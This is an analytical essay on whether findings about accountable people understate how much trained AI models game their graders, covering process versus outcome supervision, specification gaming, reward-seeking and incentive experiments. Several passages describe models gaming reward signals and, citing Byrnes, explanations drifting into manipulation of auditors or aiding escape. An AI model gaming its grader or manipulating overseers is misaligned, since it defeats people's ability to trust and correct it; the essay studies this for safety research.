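# Optimization strength as a difference between accountable people and trained AI models

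## Why might results about accountable people mislead us about trained models?

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others who can reward or penalize them. Psychologists have studied for decades how this expectation changes human judgment. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers ask who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. Depending on these details, accountability can change how an intelligence analyst thinks, or only what the analyst tells the boss.

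Much of the debate is about what people should be accountable for. Evaluators can judge how a person reached a decision regardless of its result, which is called process accountability, or judge the result regardless of how the person reached it, which is called outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) sets out the usual case for each. Judging the process seems fairer because people control their methods but not their luck. But people who answer only for process can follow an approved routine, fail, and use the routine as an excuse. Most workplaces mix the two. For example, a bank may reward traders for profit but fire any who made it by breaking the risk limits.

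People also game both outcome and process accountability, meaning they raise their score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The food company H. J. Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Tetlock and Mellers recount that the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services they had not yet received, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the firm money. Analysts game process accountability by spending their effort on convincing superiors that their analysis was rigorous.

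### Supervising a model

People who train AI models face a similar choice. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines outcome supervision as feedback on a final result, and process supervision as feedback on each step of the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares process supervision to a teacher who points to line 3 of a proof and explains that the logic fails there.

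The case for supervising a model's process also sounds familiar from research on accountable people. The research organization Ought argued that process supervision suits tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can wait thirty years for the result, and that capable systems will eventually game any measure of outcomes. Early experiments gave the approach some support, though for other reasons. In Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), scoring models chose from 500 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem. Those trained on step-by-step feedback chose better than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data. This was partly because checking only the final answer gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

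Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, have since weakened the idea that outcome supervision is inherently harder to learn from. They proved that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possibilities, it needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The theorem doesn't address whether a model will game the feedback. Human experiments have mostly favored process accountability, but that result may not carry over to gaming by trained models.

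Accountability and supervision work differently, though, despite the matching vocabulary. An accountable person foresees the evaluation and adjusts, while supervision changes the model itself, whether or not the model predicts the evaluation.

### How training works

The procedure varies between developers, but the outline is this:

1. **Pretraining.** Developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The network can now imitate many kinds of writing, good and bad.
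2. **Sampling.** Developers give the model a task and collect many different responses. At this point it helps to see the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability.
3. **Scoring.** A grader assigns each response a number, the reward. The grader may be a person, a program such as a test suite, or another model.
4. **Adjustment.** An algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that higher-scoring responses become more probable and lower-scoring ones less so.
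5. **Repetition.** Developers run steps 2 to 4 again, many times over.

Steps 2 to 5 are reinforcement learning (RL). Under process supervision the loop is the same, except that the grader checks the intermediate steps.

The effects of a grader's small preferences accumulate in this loop. To use invented numbers, suppose one response in a hundred contains an impressive but irrelevant statistic, the grader scores such responses a little higher, and each round of training raises the odds of producing one by a tenth. After fifty rounds, more than half of the responses contain the statistic. This can happen without anyone asking for it and without the model having formed any view about what the grader likes.

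### A forecaster and a model

Suppose a human forecaster estimates the probability that a central bank will cut its interest rate before June and writes a page of reasoning. A reviewer scores the page on its use of past cases, its treatment of contrary evidence and its sources, regardless of whether the forecast comes true. A model then answers the same question with the same kind of page, and a grader applies the same criteria.

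A human forecaster and a model can use the same easy tricks when explaining a forecast. They can settle on a number first and then look for a past frequency that fits it, raise a weak objection in order to dismiss it, or cite reports that played no part in the forecast. But the model gets far more practice. The forecaster might write a hundred explanations a year alongside other work and have them scored now and then, while the model might write hundreds of thousands during training, with every score used to adjust its weights.

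Neither the reviewer nor the grader sees the thinking itself. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) makes the point for language models: a model's chain of thought precedes its answer, but an observer cannot verify that the answer depended on it. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, goes further. A model that alternates between private thinking and printed steps is producing each printed step as the outcome of a process that nobody inspects, so calling the arrangement "process-based" is, to Byrnes, "almost a shell game". Byrnes expects that explanations written for human auditors would gradually grow more elaborate, then shade into subtle manipulation, and even into disinformation where the auditors cannot check the facts. (Byrnes also considers this much less dangerous than a model manipulating its auditors into helping it escape.)

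The forecaster's written reasoning has the same weakness. People can write a persuasive justification after the fact, and a reviewer who scores it is, strictly speaking, scoring an outcome of the forecaster's thinking. So the difference between the two cases can't simply be whether the reasoning is visible. If models are worse, the most obvious candidate explanation is a difference in how strongly people and models are optimized for the score.

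### The argument

Optimization strength, or "pressure" for short, is how far a process moves behavior toward whatever scores highest, compared with behavior before the process began. With that definition the argument runs:

1. People in accountability experiments put weak pressure on the score.
2. Training puts strong pressure on the score.
3. Gaming grows with pressure.
4. Therefore the human experiments understate how much a trained model will game its grader.

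An early, related argument appears in Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted to test "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Language models of the time could not debate well enough, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists*, expressed confidence that lessons from the human case "can be transferred to ML" (machine learning).

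Irving and Askell were more careful in the longer paper. In one prototype, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only a single pixel from each debater at the end. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell could not tell whether honesty was the stronger strategy or people are just poor liars. A judge could ruin the game by asking both players to list as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, since a human liar struggles to invent them that fast. Experts posed a similar problem, because most have only practiced telling the truth about their subject. A debate scheme could therefore look safe with human debaters and fail with trained models.

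That worry is about skill and willingness to deceive, but the argument here covers gaming of any kind. The practical obstacle is also smaller now because language models can act as the debaters, as ESSEC Metalab points out in a commentary on the proposal. Researchers no longer need human stand-ins for every question, but they still have decades of findings about accountable people and must decide how much to rely on them.

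Testing premise 1 would require experiments that contain an exploitable flaw, give people time to find it, and vary how much they gain by using it. A study in which nobody gamed the score is weak evidence if the score had no flaw that its subjects could have discovered. The premise is also narrower than it may look. The Heinz managers had large bonuses at stake and plenty of time, and they pushed quite hard, so weak pressure may be due more to how experiments are set up than to people themselves.

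Premise 2 requires measuring how far training moves a policy from its starting point. Real training only approximates its objective, so we can't assume that a model trained to maximize a reward will act in a way that maximizes it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and challenges it. The argument still holds without the assumption, because it requires only that training optimize more strongly than people do. A $50 prize and ten thousand weight updates have no common unit, so it makes sense to compare their effects on behavior, by measuring how much the share of padded pages rose among the forecasters and how much it rose in the model's output.

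I don't think premise 3 holds in general. Whether pressure produces gaming depends on what scores highest. If careful forecasting scores highest, more pressure yields more careful forecasting. Debate relies on a similar hope, that the most convincing argument available will be a true one. To test the premise, researchers would hold the grader fixed, increase the pressure, and track quality with a measure that isn't part of the reward. In the central-bank example, they could wait until June and compare the forecasts with what happened. If scores keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the extra pressure is producing gaming.

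Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if other things are roughly equal. Professional pride may keep a forecaster from padding a page, and a model may or may not have a similar restraint. The graders may also differ. For example, a program that checks every citation catches a trick that a tired reviewer would miss.

The most direct evidence would come from giving people and models the same task and comparing them. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) comes close to this in auditing, where researchers already know a good deal about how pressure affects human judgment. Across twelve model settings from four model families, the models changed their estimates when challenged by the partner in charge of the audit, by peers or by a reviewer at another firm. A challenge from the client's chief financial officer changed the estimates in only a few settings.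 These results help show whether trained models yield to social pressure as people do, but the study did not test what would happen if a developer trained a model with the partner's approval as the reward.

The argument also concerns how much gaming occurs and leaves open whether process or outcome supervision is better. Irving and Askell thought that findings about which debate format works better were more likely to carry over to AI than findings that a particular format works. The same could be true of comparisons between process and outcome supervision. The ranking found in people holds if training increases gaming of both kinds of score about equally, but it could flip if training increases one much more than the other.

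### More gaming, or different gaming?

The claim that models game more than people do is different from the claim that they game in ways people do not, though people often confuse the two. In the running example, more gaming would mean that the model looks for a convenient past frequency on sixty pages in a hundred, while the forecaster does so on ten. Different gaming would mean that the model finds an odd phrase that happens to raise an automated grader's score, but that no human reader would find persuasive and no human forecaster would think to try.

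*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls such behavior "specification gaming", where an algorithm meets its stated objective by means that have nothing to do with what the operator wanted. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing video game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person might do that too, for fun, but few people would think it was what they had been asked to do. People also have tricks that a model writing isolated forecasts has little chance to use, such as withholding information from colleagues.

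The numbered argument supports only the claim that models game more than people do. Showing that they game differently requires a further premise about search, either that training samples responses people would never consider or that an automated grader has flaws a human reviewer lacks. If models merely game more, people designing oversight can still use human studies to decide where to look, and should expect the familiar tricks at higher rates. But a list of human tricks will have gaps if models game differently, and a reviewer who checks only for those tricks could pass a page where the model games the score in some other way.

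### Two meanings of optimization strength

"Optimization strength" can refer to the training process or to the model's own planning when it runs, and the two can differ in strength. Byrnes separates them by describing two ways a system could become dangerous. In the first, a model does something mildly bad without any particular intention, the behavior happens to score well, and training reinforces it until the model does it often and skillfully. In the second, a model that has never misbehaved works out for itself that misbehaving would serve a goal it has acquired, and acts on that plan.

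The irrelevant statistic is an example of optimization in the training sense. Fifty rounds of adjustment can leave a model with a strong habit of padding its pages, even if it does no planning when it writes one. The other sense applies to a model that, before writing, considers what the grader tends to reward and writes the page accordingly. A forecaster who studies the reviewer's tastes does much the same thing. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, as distinct from having habits that happen to score well.

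Premise 2 is about training, so it can be true of a model that never thinks about its grader. Researchers could test the premise by comparing the model's pages before and after training. To test for reward-seeking, they would instead change what the model believes about the grader, keep the task the same, and see whether the page changes.

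## What did the accountability experiments test, and could their subjects have gamed them?

For decades, psychologists have varied what people believe about their evaluators and observed how their answers change. In 1983 Philip Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues and told them they would have to justify their answers. According to *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, people who knew what their audience thought took positions closer to the audience's. People who didn't know showed more complex reasoning when they wrote down their private thoughts.

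Tetlock's explanation is that people want approval and would rather not think harder than they have to. Agreeing with an audience whose views they know satisfies both motives, since few audiences demand rigorous arguments for what they already believe. When people don't know the audience's views, they can't simply agree, so they prepare for objections from several sides, which takes real thought. But people who learn that they are accountable only after they have committed to a position tend to spend their effort defending it. In another of Tetlock's experiments, accountability kept people from giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew about it before they saw any evidence.

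Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the field turned such findings into a list of conditions. Accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they expect an audience that

- holds views they don't know,
- cares about accuracy,
- is more interested in how they reached a judgment than in which judgment they reached,
- is reasonably well informed, and
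- has a legitimate reason to ask.

In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, a magazine for US federal managers, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

People who know what their audience wants adjust their ratings and reasoning as well as their opinions. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, had 247 undergraduates rate job performance after watching a videotaped simulation. Accountable raters who heard that earlier ratings had been too low gave higher ones. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect on methods of reasoning. In an advertising agency, the research department tends to like managers who decide by numbers, while the creative department likes managers who rely on empathy and personal judgment. Managers who have to justify themselves may decide in whichever way their own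 department prefers. Judging the process therefore doesn't prevent gaming if everyone knows which process the reviewer likes.

Even being accountable to an audience with unknown views can make people's judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to make predictions from useful information, sometimes mixed with information that had no predictive value. The useless information made accountable people's predictions less extreme. For example, someone who expects good grades from a hardworking student might become less confident on learning that the student owns a bicycle. Accountable people also responded more to additional useful information, so they seem to have been trying to use all the information they were given.

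If the audience's approval is the score, and the score is supposed to measure good judgment, then agreeing with the audience is a form of gaming, because it raises the score without improving judgment. People in Tetlock's experiments did this with no practice and no large prize, though some of them may have sincerely changed their minds, as Sluga notes. The bicycle case is even less clear, because a person may reasonably assume that an experimenter who supplies a fact thinks it is relevant.

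In most later experiments on process accountability, participants had no opportunity to agree with their audience. Patil and colleagues point out that people who answered for their process usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, whereas people who answered for outcomes often knew the standard. The process groups also tended to get an interview, which may have signaled respect, while many outcome groups got only a bonus or a score. Both differences could have made process accountability look better than it would in an organization with a published checklist.

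### Process against outcome in the laboratory

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran three influential experiments comparing what they called procedural and outcome accountability. Participants judged other people's attitudes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that procedural accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either of the first two experiments. It improved calibration in one, meaning that things people gave a 70% chance turned out to be true closer to 70% of the time. In the other it improved discrimination, meaning that people were better at giving higher probabilities to the things that turned out to be true. Better calibration alone is fairly weak evidence of better judgment, because a weather forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day will be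 well calibrated without helping anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, asked whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. The full design appears in the thesis by de Langhe, in *Contingencies*. In the first of three studies, 131 students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly buyers. The phones differed in color, shape and number of buttons, and after each of 120 predictions the computer displayed the true popularity.

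For some students, each feature added a fixed amount to popularity:

S = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a, b and c stand for the three features, and each is either 0 or 1. The other students faced a harder rule:

popularity = 7 − ⅔(S − 4)²

Under this rule, phones with a middling S were the most popular, so no feature helped on its own. Both versions also included random noise.

Students in the process group expected to be interviewed about their strategy and scored on how well they explained it. Students in the outcome group expected to be scored on accuracy. All of them signed a form that let the researchers share their scores with other participants and instructors, so their reputations were somewhat at stake.

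The process group made smaller errors on the simple task, and the groups did equally well on the hard one. A second study with 87 students gave the same pattern, with average errors on the simple task of 2.46 for process and 2.73 for outcome on a scale from 0 to 10. In the third, which used only a simple task and 86 students, the errors were 1.38 and 1.71. de Langhe and colleagues think that process accountability encourages people to work out how much each feature counts, which pays off when the features simply add up. Students who scored low on a test of analytical reasoning gained the most, presumably because the others would have done this anyway. (Patil and colleagues describe the hard task as a win for outcome accountability, but the original studies found no difference there.)

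Hoffmann and colleagues then compared process accountability with no accountability instructions. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated the toxicity of pictured bugs from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of its estimates, chosen at random, so that another person could make the same estimate. This didn't make them more accurate. A second experiment, with 110 people and a task in which the features' effects simply added up, found no benefit either, although de Langhe and colleagues had found one on this kind of task.

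Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier work because outcome accountability made people perform worse. Their own experiments do not settle this, because they paid all participants for accuracy, so even the comparison group had some reason to worry about outcomes.

Misconduct rarely comes up in this literature, but Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, studied investment decisions under moral hazard, where the person who decides can gain from a risk while someone else bears the loss. In three studies with different tasks and samples, people invested other people's money. Participants with more power chose more selfishly, but only without suitable accountability. Having to answer for how they made their decisions reduced selfish choices.

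### Ten months of forecasting

The longest comparison ran outside the laboratory, from August 2014 to June 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be accountable for process, for outcome or for an equal mix of the two. A separately recruited comparison group was accountable for neither. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise their answers until each question closed.

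The outcome group received Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in a forecast's probabilities. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who says a missile test is 80% likely scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The process group received a score out of 100. Half of it came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied a set of forecasting guidelines. The other half depended on how many forecasts people made per question, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news links they clicked, and how many explanations they marked as important. The organizers chose these four measures because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, but that correlation may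 not hold once people earn points for the behavior.

When the organizers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over the season. It was less robust for individual forecasters and disappeared on one measure of individual accuracy. The unaccountable group scored 0.41, but it was recruited separately, so that comparison is only rough.

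The process group was better at persuading people. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one of its explanations, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Those changes usually improved the reader's forecast, but by no more than changes prompted by the outcome group's explanations.

### Pooling nine experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments from seven papers and found no clear overall difference between outcome and process accountability. The pooled difference was −0.09 standard deviations (95% interval −0.21 to 0.03), where negative numbers favor outcome accountability. When they split the experiments by difficulty, people did better under outcome accountability on complex tasks (−0.48) and under process accountability on simple ones (0.96).

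But their table of studies contains mistakes. It lists the same group sizes, 207 people in the outcome group and 215 in the process group, for both the forecasting tournament and a computer simulation of decision-making. Those sizes fit the tournament, whose dropout figures imply groups of roughly 200 to 300. For a study of job interviews, the table lists 80 people in the outcome group and none in the process group, which would leave no comparison group. The rows add up to 1,362 participants, while the text gives 1,080.

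The total would be exactly right if the simulation's second row had the same 44 and 46 people as its first row, and the interview study's missing group had 50. This is a guess, but the published intervals support it. The interval for complex tasks is about as wide as 800 people would produce, and too wide for the 1,130 in the table, so the mistakes were probably in the table, not the calculation.

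The entry for de Langhe and colleagues is more worrying. Sharon and colleagues list it as a single American experiment on a highly complex task, with 43 people in the outcome group and 44 in the process group. The original paper came from Rotterdam and reported three studies. The second had 87 participants, and its reported statistics imply that 43 did the simple task and 44 the hard one. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the entry compares two tasks instead of two kinds of accountability. Either way, the "complex" label doesn't fit a study where half the participants did a simple task and accountability made no difference on the hard one.

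The complexity ratings are also crude. Predicting the popularity of a phone from three features got the same rating as forecasting world politics.

Even without these problems, the experiments disagree too much to give one dependable average. Sharon and colleagues put heterogeneity at 96%, meaning that chance explains very little of the variation between results. Yet their intervals are about as narrow as if every experiment had measured the same effect. A rough recalculation that lets the effect vary widens the margin on either side of the pooled difference from 0.12 to about 0.6. The split by complexity is an interesting hypothesis, and the tournament fits it, but nine experiments are too few to establish it. Sharon and colleagues also had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, whose paper lacked the necessary averages.

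### Chances to game the score

These comparisons all concern the quality of judgment. Whether people could have raised their scores without judging well is a separate question that depends on what they knew about the score, how often they saw it and what they stood to gain. The table gives these details for the experiments with long runs of judgments.

| Experiment and score | Judgments per person | How often people learned their score | What depended on it | High score without good judgment? |
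|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langhe and colleagues, accuracy | 120 in the first study, 142 in the third | True answer after each prediction, except for the last 32 in the third study; overall score promised for the end | Reputation; pay or course credit was fixed | Hardly |
| de Langhe and colleagues, explanation | One interview about all the predictions | Once, promised for the end | Reputation; pay or course credit was fixed | Yes, by describing a better strategy than the one used |
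| Hoffmann and colleagues, accuracy | 250, then 60 without feedback | After each of the 250 | Average bonus of €2.90 or 5.49 Swiss francs | Hardly |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, explanation | 20 | Not during the session | Chance of a €50 voucher | Yes, by explaining a poor estimate clearly |
| Forecasting tournament, accuracy | Up to 137 questions, with revisions | About three times a month | Place in a ranking | Partly, by choosing easy questions |
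| Forecasting tournament, process | Explanations for up to 137 questions | Monthly | Place in a ranking and a possible title | Yes, by adding links, clicks and impressive explanations |

People had almost no way to game the laboratory accuracy scores. A computer compared each prediction with a value calculated from a formula, and the only practical way to come close was to learn how the features worked. Over hundreds of rounds of feedback, people learned to predict better. Since there was so little to exploit, the fact that nobody gamed the scores is almost no evidence of people's honesty.

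Explanations were much easier to game, but the researchers mostly didn't measure them. A student in the phone experiment could have guessed by feel for 120 rounds and then claimed to have carefully weighed color, shape and buttons. The main results would not have revealed this, because they compared the accuracy of the predictions. The third study came close to testing for it. De Langhe and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each student's predictions to estimate whether the student was weighing features or recalling similar phones. Comparing those estimates with the students' own descriptions of their strategies would have shown how many gave a flattering account.

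Hoffmann and colleagues had a better check on explanations. They tied the voucher to how closely another person could reproduce an estimate from its explanation, after any mention of the number was removed. An elegant explanation that had nothing to do with the estimate would be little help, but a clear and faithful explanation of a bad estimate could still win the voucher. They also rated how much information each explanation contained, and these ratings had almost no relation to how accurate people were at the end of training. A grader who rewarded informative explanations would therefore not have been selecting the more accurate people.

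The tournament gave people the best opportunity for gaming, and its results look at least a little like gaming. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations but made worse forecasts. Its explanations were also rated more useful, though most of that advantage disappeared once the organizers accounted for their length and the number of guidelines their writers reported using. A forecaster trying to impress the raters might well write longer explanations and report using more guidelines.

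The process group may also have honestly put their effort into explanations because the organizers had asked them for good ones. In every group, forecasters who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, which empty box-ticking would not produce. More accurate forecasters also tended to write explanations that raters found more useful. To separate padding from effort, the organizers could have checked whether people read the articles they clicked on, or whether the extra links supported the forecast.

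The organizers also made gaming harder by keeping the formula secret. Forecasters knew in general how the behavioral half of the score worked, but not which behaviors counted. With only one process score a month, a forecaster would have needed much of the season to work out that clicking on news stories earned points. Publishing the formula and reporting scores daily would have been a much harder test of the forecasters' restraint.

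The accuracy score rewarded honest probabilities, but forecasters could still game it. They saw their average score over the questions they had chosen to answer, so they could improve it by answering only near-certain ones. The organizers adjusted for question difficulty when they analyzed individuals, which was sensible for measuring skill but would also have removed the benefit of this trick from the results. Rankings also give a forecaster who cares only about finishing first a reason to make overconfident bets, since these may offer a better chance of winning than honest probabilities, even though most of them fail.

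Pitesa and Thau gave people a clearer motive, since a selfish investment could benefit whoever made it. Their results show that expecting to explain a decision can restrain people, but not what would happen if the same people made hundreds of these decisions and learned which explanations their evaluators accepted.

The known-audience experiments are still the best evidence that people will give evaluators what they want, and people did so after little more than a hint about the evaluator's views. The other experiments could have revealed only fairly obvious gaming, because their subjects didn't know the standard, had little practice with it, or gave explanations that nobody checked for truth. None of the experiments in the table varied how much people could gain from a flaw in the score, so they don't show how quickly gaming grows with the incentive. They also don't show how much gaming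 people would do if they knew the scoring rule and had time to practice.

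## How hard do people push on an incentive?

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments that vary only the reward for doing a task well, which the accountability experiments mostly didn't do. If people optimize a score only weakly, raising the reward should change their behavior only a little. They might respond weakly because they can't turn extra effort into a higher score, because they stop once the score seems good enough, or because they have an intrinsic motive, a reason to do the work well or honestly that doesn't depend on the reward.

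All of these could also limit gaming. But some might fade after people have been judged by a measure for years, and hardly any experiments last long enough to find out.

### Paying people more

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied whether people earned nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. They chose the studies informally and counted results instead of pooling them, so they could have missed small effects. Still, they found no replicated case in which raising the stakes eliminated a well-established error of judgment.

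Money improved performance mainly on tasks where extra effort helped. In one experiment, people studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a firm, such as a rule about keeping spoiled checks. People who earned ten cents for each control they remembered, with a bonus for the top scorers, worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 controls instead of 9.8. When people just had to recognize the controls on a list, the reward raised scores only slightly, from 15.8 to 16.3.

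Extra effort can even make people do worse. Another experiment asked people to predict which students had won honors, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People who were offered no reward mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those offered ten cents per prediction tended to trust their own judgment instead, and got 63% right.

Most of these rewards were small, and critics often object that people would do better if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that people often get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. Some students could win 130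 shillings for a correct answer and others 13,000, which was more than the typical student's monthly income.

The hundredfold increase made students spend about 40% longer on each question, an extra 72 seconds on average. Their accuracy on questions like the bat and ball rose by about 10 percentage points. On the other five kinds of task, Enke and colleagues found no clear improvement. A panel of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that performance would rise by about a quarter. Enke and colleagues think that most students lacked the right way of looking at the problems, which extra time doesn't supply. A student who spent another minute on a question was only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

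None of this was gaming, which may respond differently to money. The Nairobi students wanted the right answer and couldn't find it, whereas someone who games a score often knows what to do and only has to decide whether to do it. A forecaster can't find out what the central bank will decide by June, however large the bonus, but a small bonus might be enough to get them to add five more links to their explanation.

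When people already know how to get more money, higher stakes change what they do. Camerer and Hogarth report that people who divided a sum between themselves and someone else usually kept substantially more when the money was real. In a study of shopping, 31% of people said they would buy an item such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when they had to pay. Money can also overcome boredom. If a red light comes on 60% of the time at random, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, but people often bet on green now and then for variety. They do this less as the prize grows.

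Finding a loophole that nobody has pointed out is harder. It resembles solving a puzzle that requires people to drop their first approach. In two experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, people took longer to solve such puzzles when they were offered money. So a larger reward may make people much more likely to use a loophole they already know about but do little to help them find a new one.

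### Why the reviews disagree

Later reviews pooled much more data and reached conflicting conclusions. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) combined 116 studies of individual incentives and found that the incentives raised performance by 0.32 standard deviations, with a slightly larger effect in the field (0.34) than in the laboratory (0.29). *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and found almost no effect in field experiments and a weak one in the laboratory.

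Publication bias explains some of this. Researchers and journals tend to favor positive, statistically significant results, and a small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. If the disappointing results go unpublished, the remaining small studies will report suspiciously large effects. Cala and colleagues found signs of this pattern. By one of their methods, significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for the bias lowered the average correlation between incentives and performance from 0.046 to about 0.02. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychology reviews corrected for it.

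But publication bias can't explain the whole gap, because the reviews disagree even before the correction. A difference of 0.32 standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, more than three times the uncorrected 0.046. (The conversion is rough, because many of the economics estimates also control for other variables.)

The reviews also covered different activities. Only 147 of the 1,568 economics estimates concern work, and the rest concern school grades, games, and charitable acts such as giving blood. The uncorrected correlations were 0.067 for work and 0.073 for games, but only 0.029 for grades, perhaps because a pupil who wants the money may not know how to do better in mathematics.

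The common scale may have made some effects look smaller than they were. Cala and colleagues converted each result to a correlation with this formula:

correlation = t / √(t² + degrees of freedom)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of observations. A t of 3 from 300 people gives a correlation of 0.17. An experiment that offers incentives to whole schools and records results for 30,000 pupils may still have a t of only 3, because pupils in the same school resemble one another. If the degrees of freedom are based on the number of pupils, the correlation is 0.017, even if each pupil improved as much as the 300 people did. It is unclear how many of the 44 studies this affects, but economists often run field experiments of this kind.

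The true effect of pay on performance is probably modest, somewhere between the two reviews' estimates. Even at 0.32 standard deviations, the average person with an incentive would do better than only about 63% of people without one. Incentives do improve performance, but an effect this size doesn't suggest that people try to earn every available point.

### Stopping at good enough

People who could raise their score further may also decide not to bother. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. To get the most from the sale, the seller would need to know what later offers might be worth and what it costs to wait. Simon's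 seller instead picks an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it.

Simon wrote this as a payoff with only two values:

V(s) = 1 if s ≥ k, otherwise 0

The offer is s, and k is the aspiration level, the lowest offer the seller considers satisfactory. The seller stops searching at the first offer for which V is 1, so someone who accepts $16,000 never learns whether a later offer would have been $25,000.

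This saves a lot of effort. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. The next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them.

Satisficing can also keep people from exploiting flaws in a score if the flaws are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draft in 500 exploits a quirk of the grader and gets full marks, and that one in five of the other drafts scores at least 80. Even a forecaster with no scruples who stops at the first draft to reach 80 will need only about five attempts, and that draft will exploit the quirk about 1% of the time. A process that generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with one that exploits the quirk 86% of the time.

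Satisficing is a poor defense against common tricks such as obvious padding. If one draft in ten contains the trick, the forecaster who stops at 80 will submit it about 36% of the time.

The aspiration level also changes. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon explained that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. He said this might even lead to the same choices as optimizing in the long run, once the resources spent on searching are taken into account. A forecaster who easily scores 80 may start aiming for 90. If the forecaster's pay depends on a ranking, the acceptable score rises whenever a rival improves. An hour-long experiment gives people little time to raise their aspirations, so it probably makes them look more easily satisfied than they would be in a job.

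### Lying when nobody can check

Sometimes people know how to raise their score, could do it without effort, and still don't. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. In a typical study, people rolled a die or flipped a coin in private, reported the result, and earned more for some results than for others. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person was lying, but they knew what the average report would be if everyone were honest.

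Suppose the best result pays $1 and the worst pays nothing. Honest people would get 50 cents on average, and people who always claimed the best result would get $1. The actual average was equivalent to about 62 cents, so people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference to how much people lied. People who reported up to 50 times in a row didn't lie more either. On a companion website, Abeler and colleagues note that in experiments with repeated coin flips, fewer than 1 in 20 people claimed to have won every time.

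Many people lied a little. For example, they reported a five on a six-sided die more than one time in six. This would make sense for someone who wants extra money but worries that a six looks suspicious.

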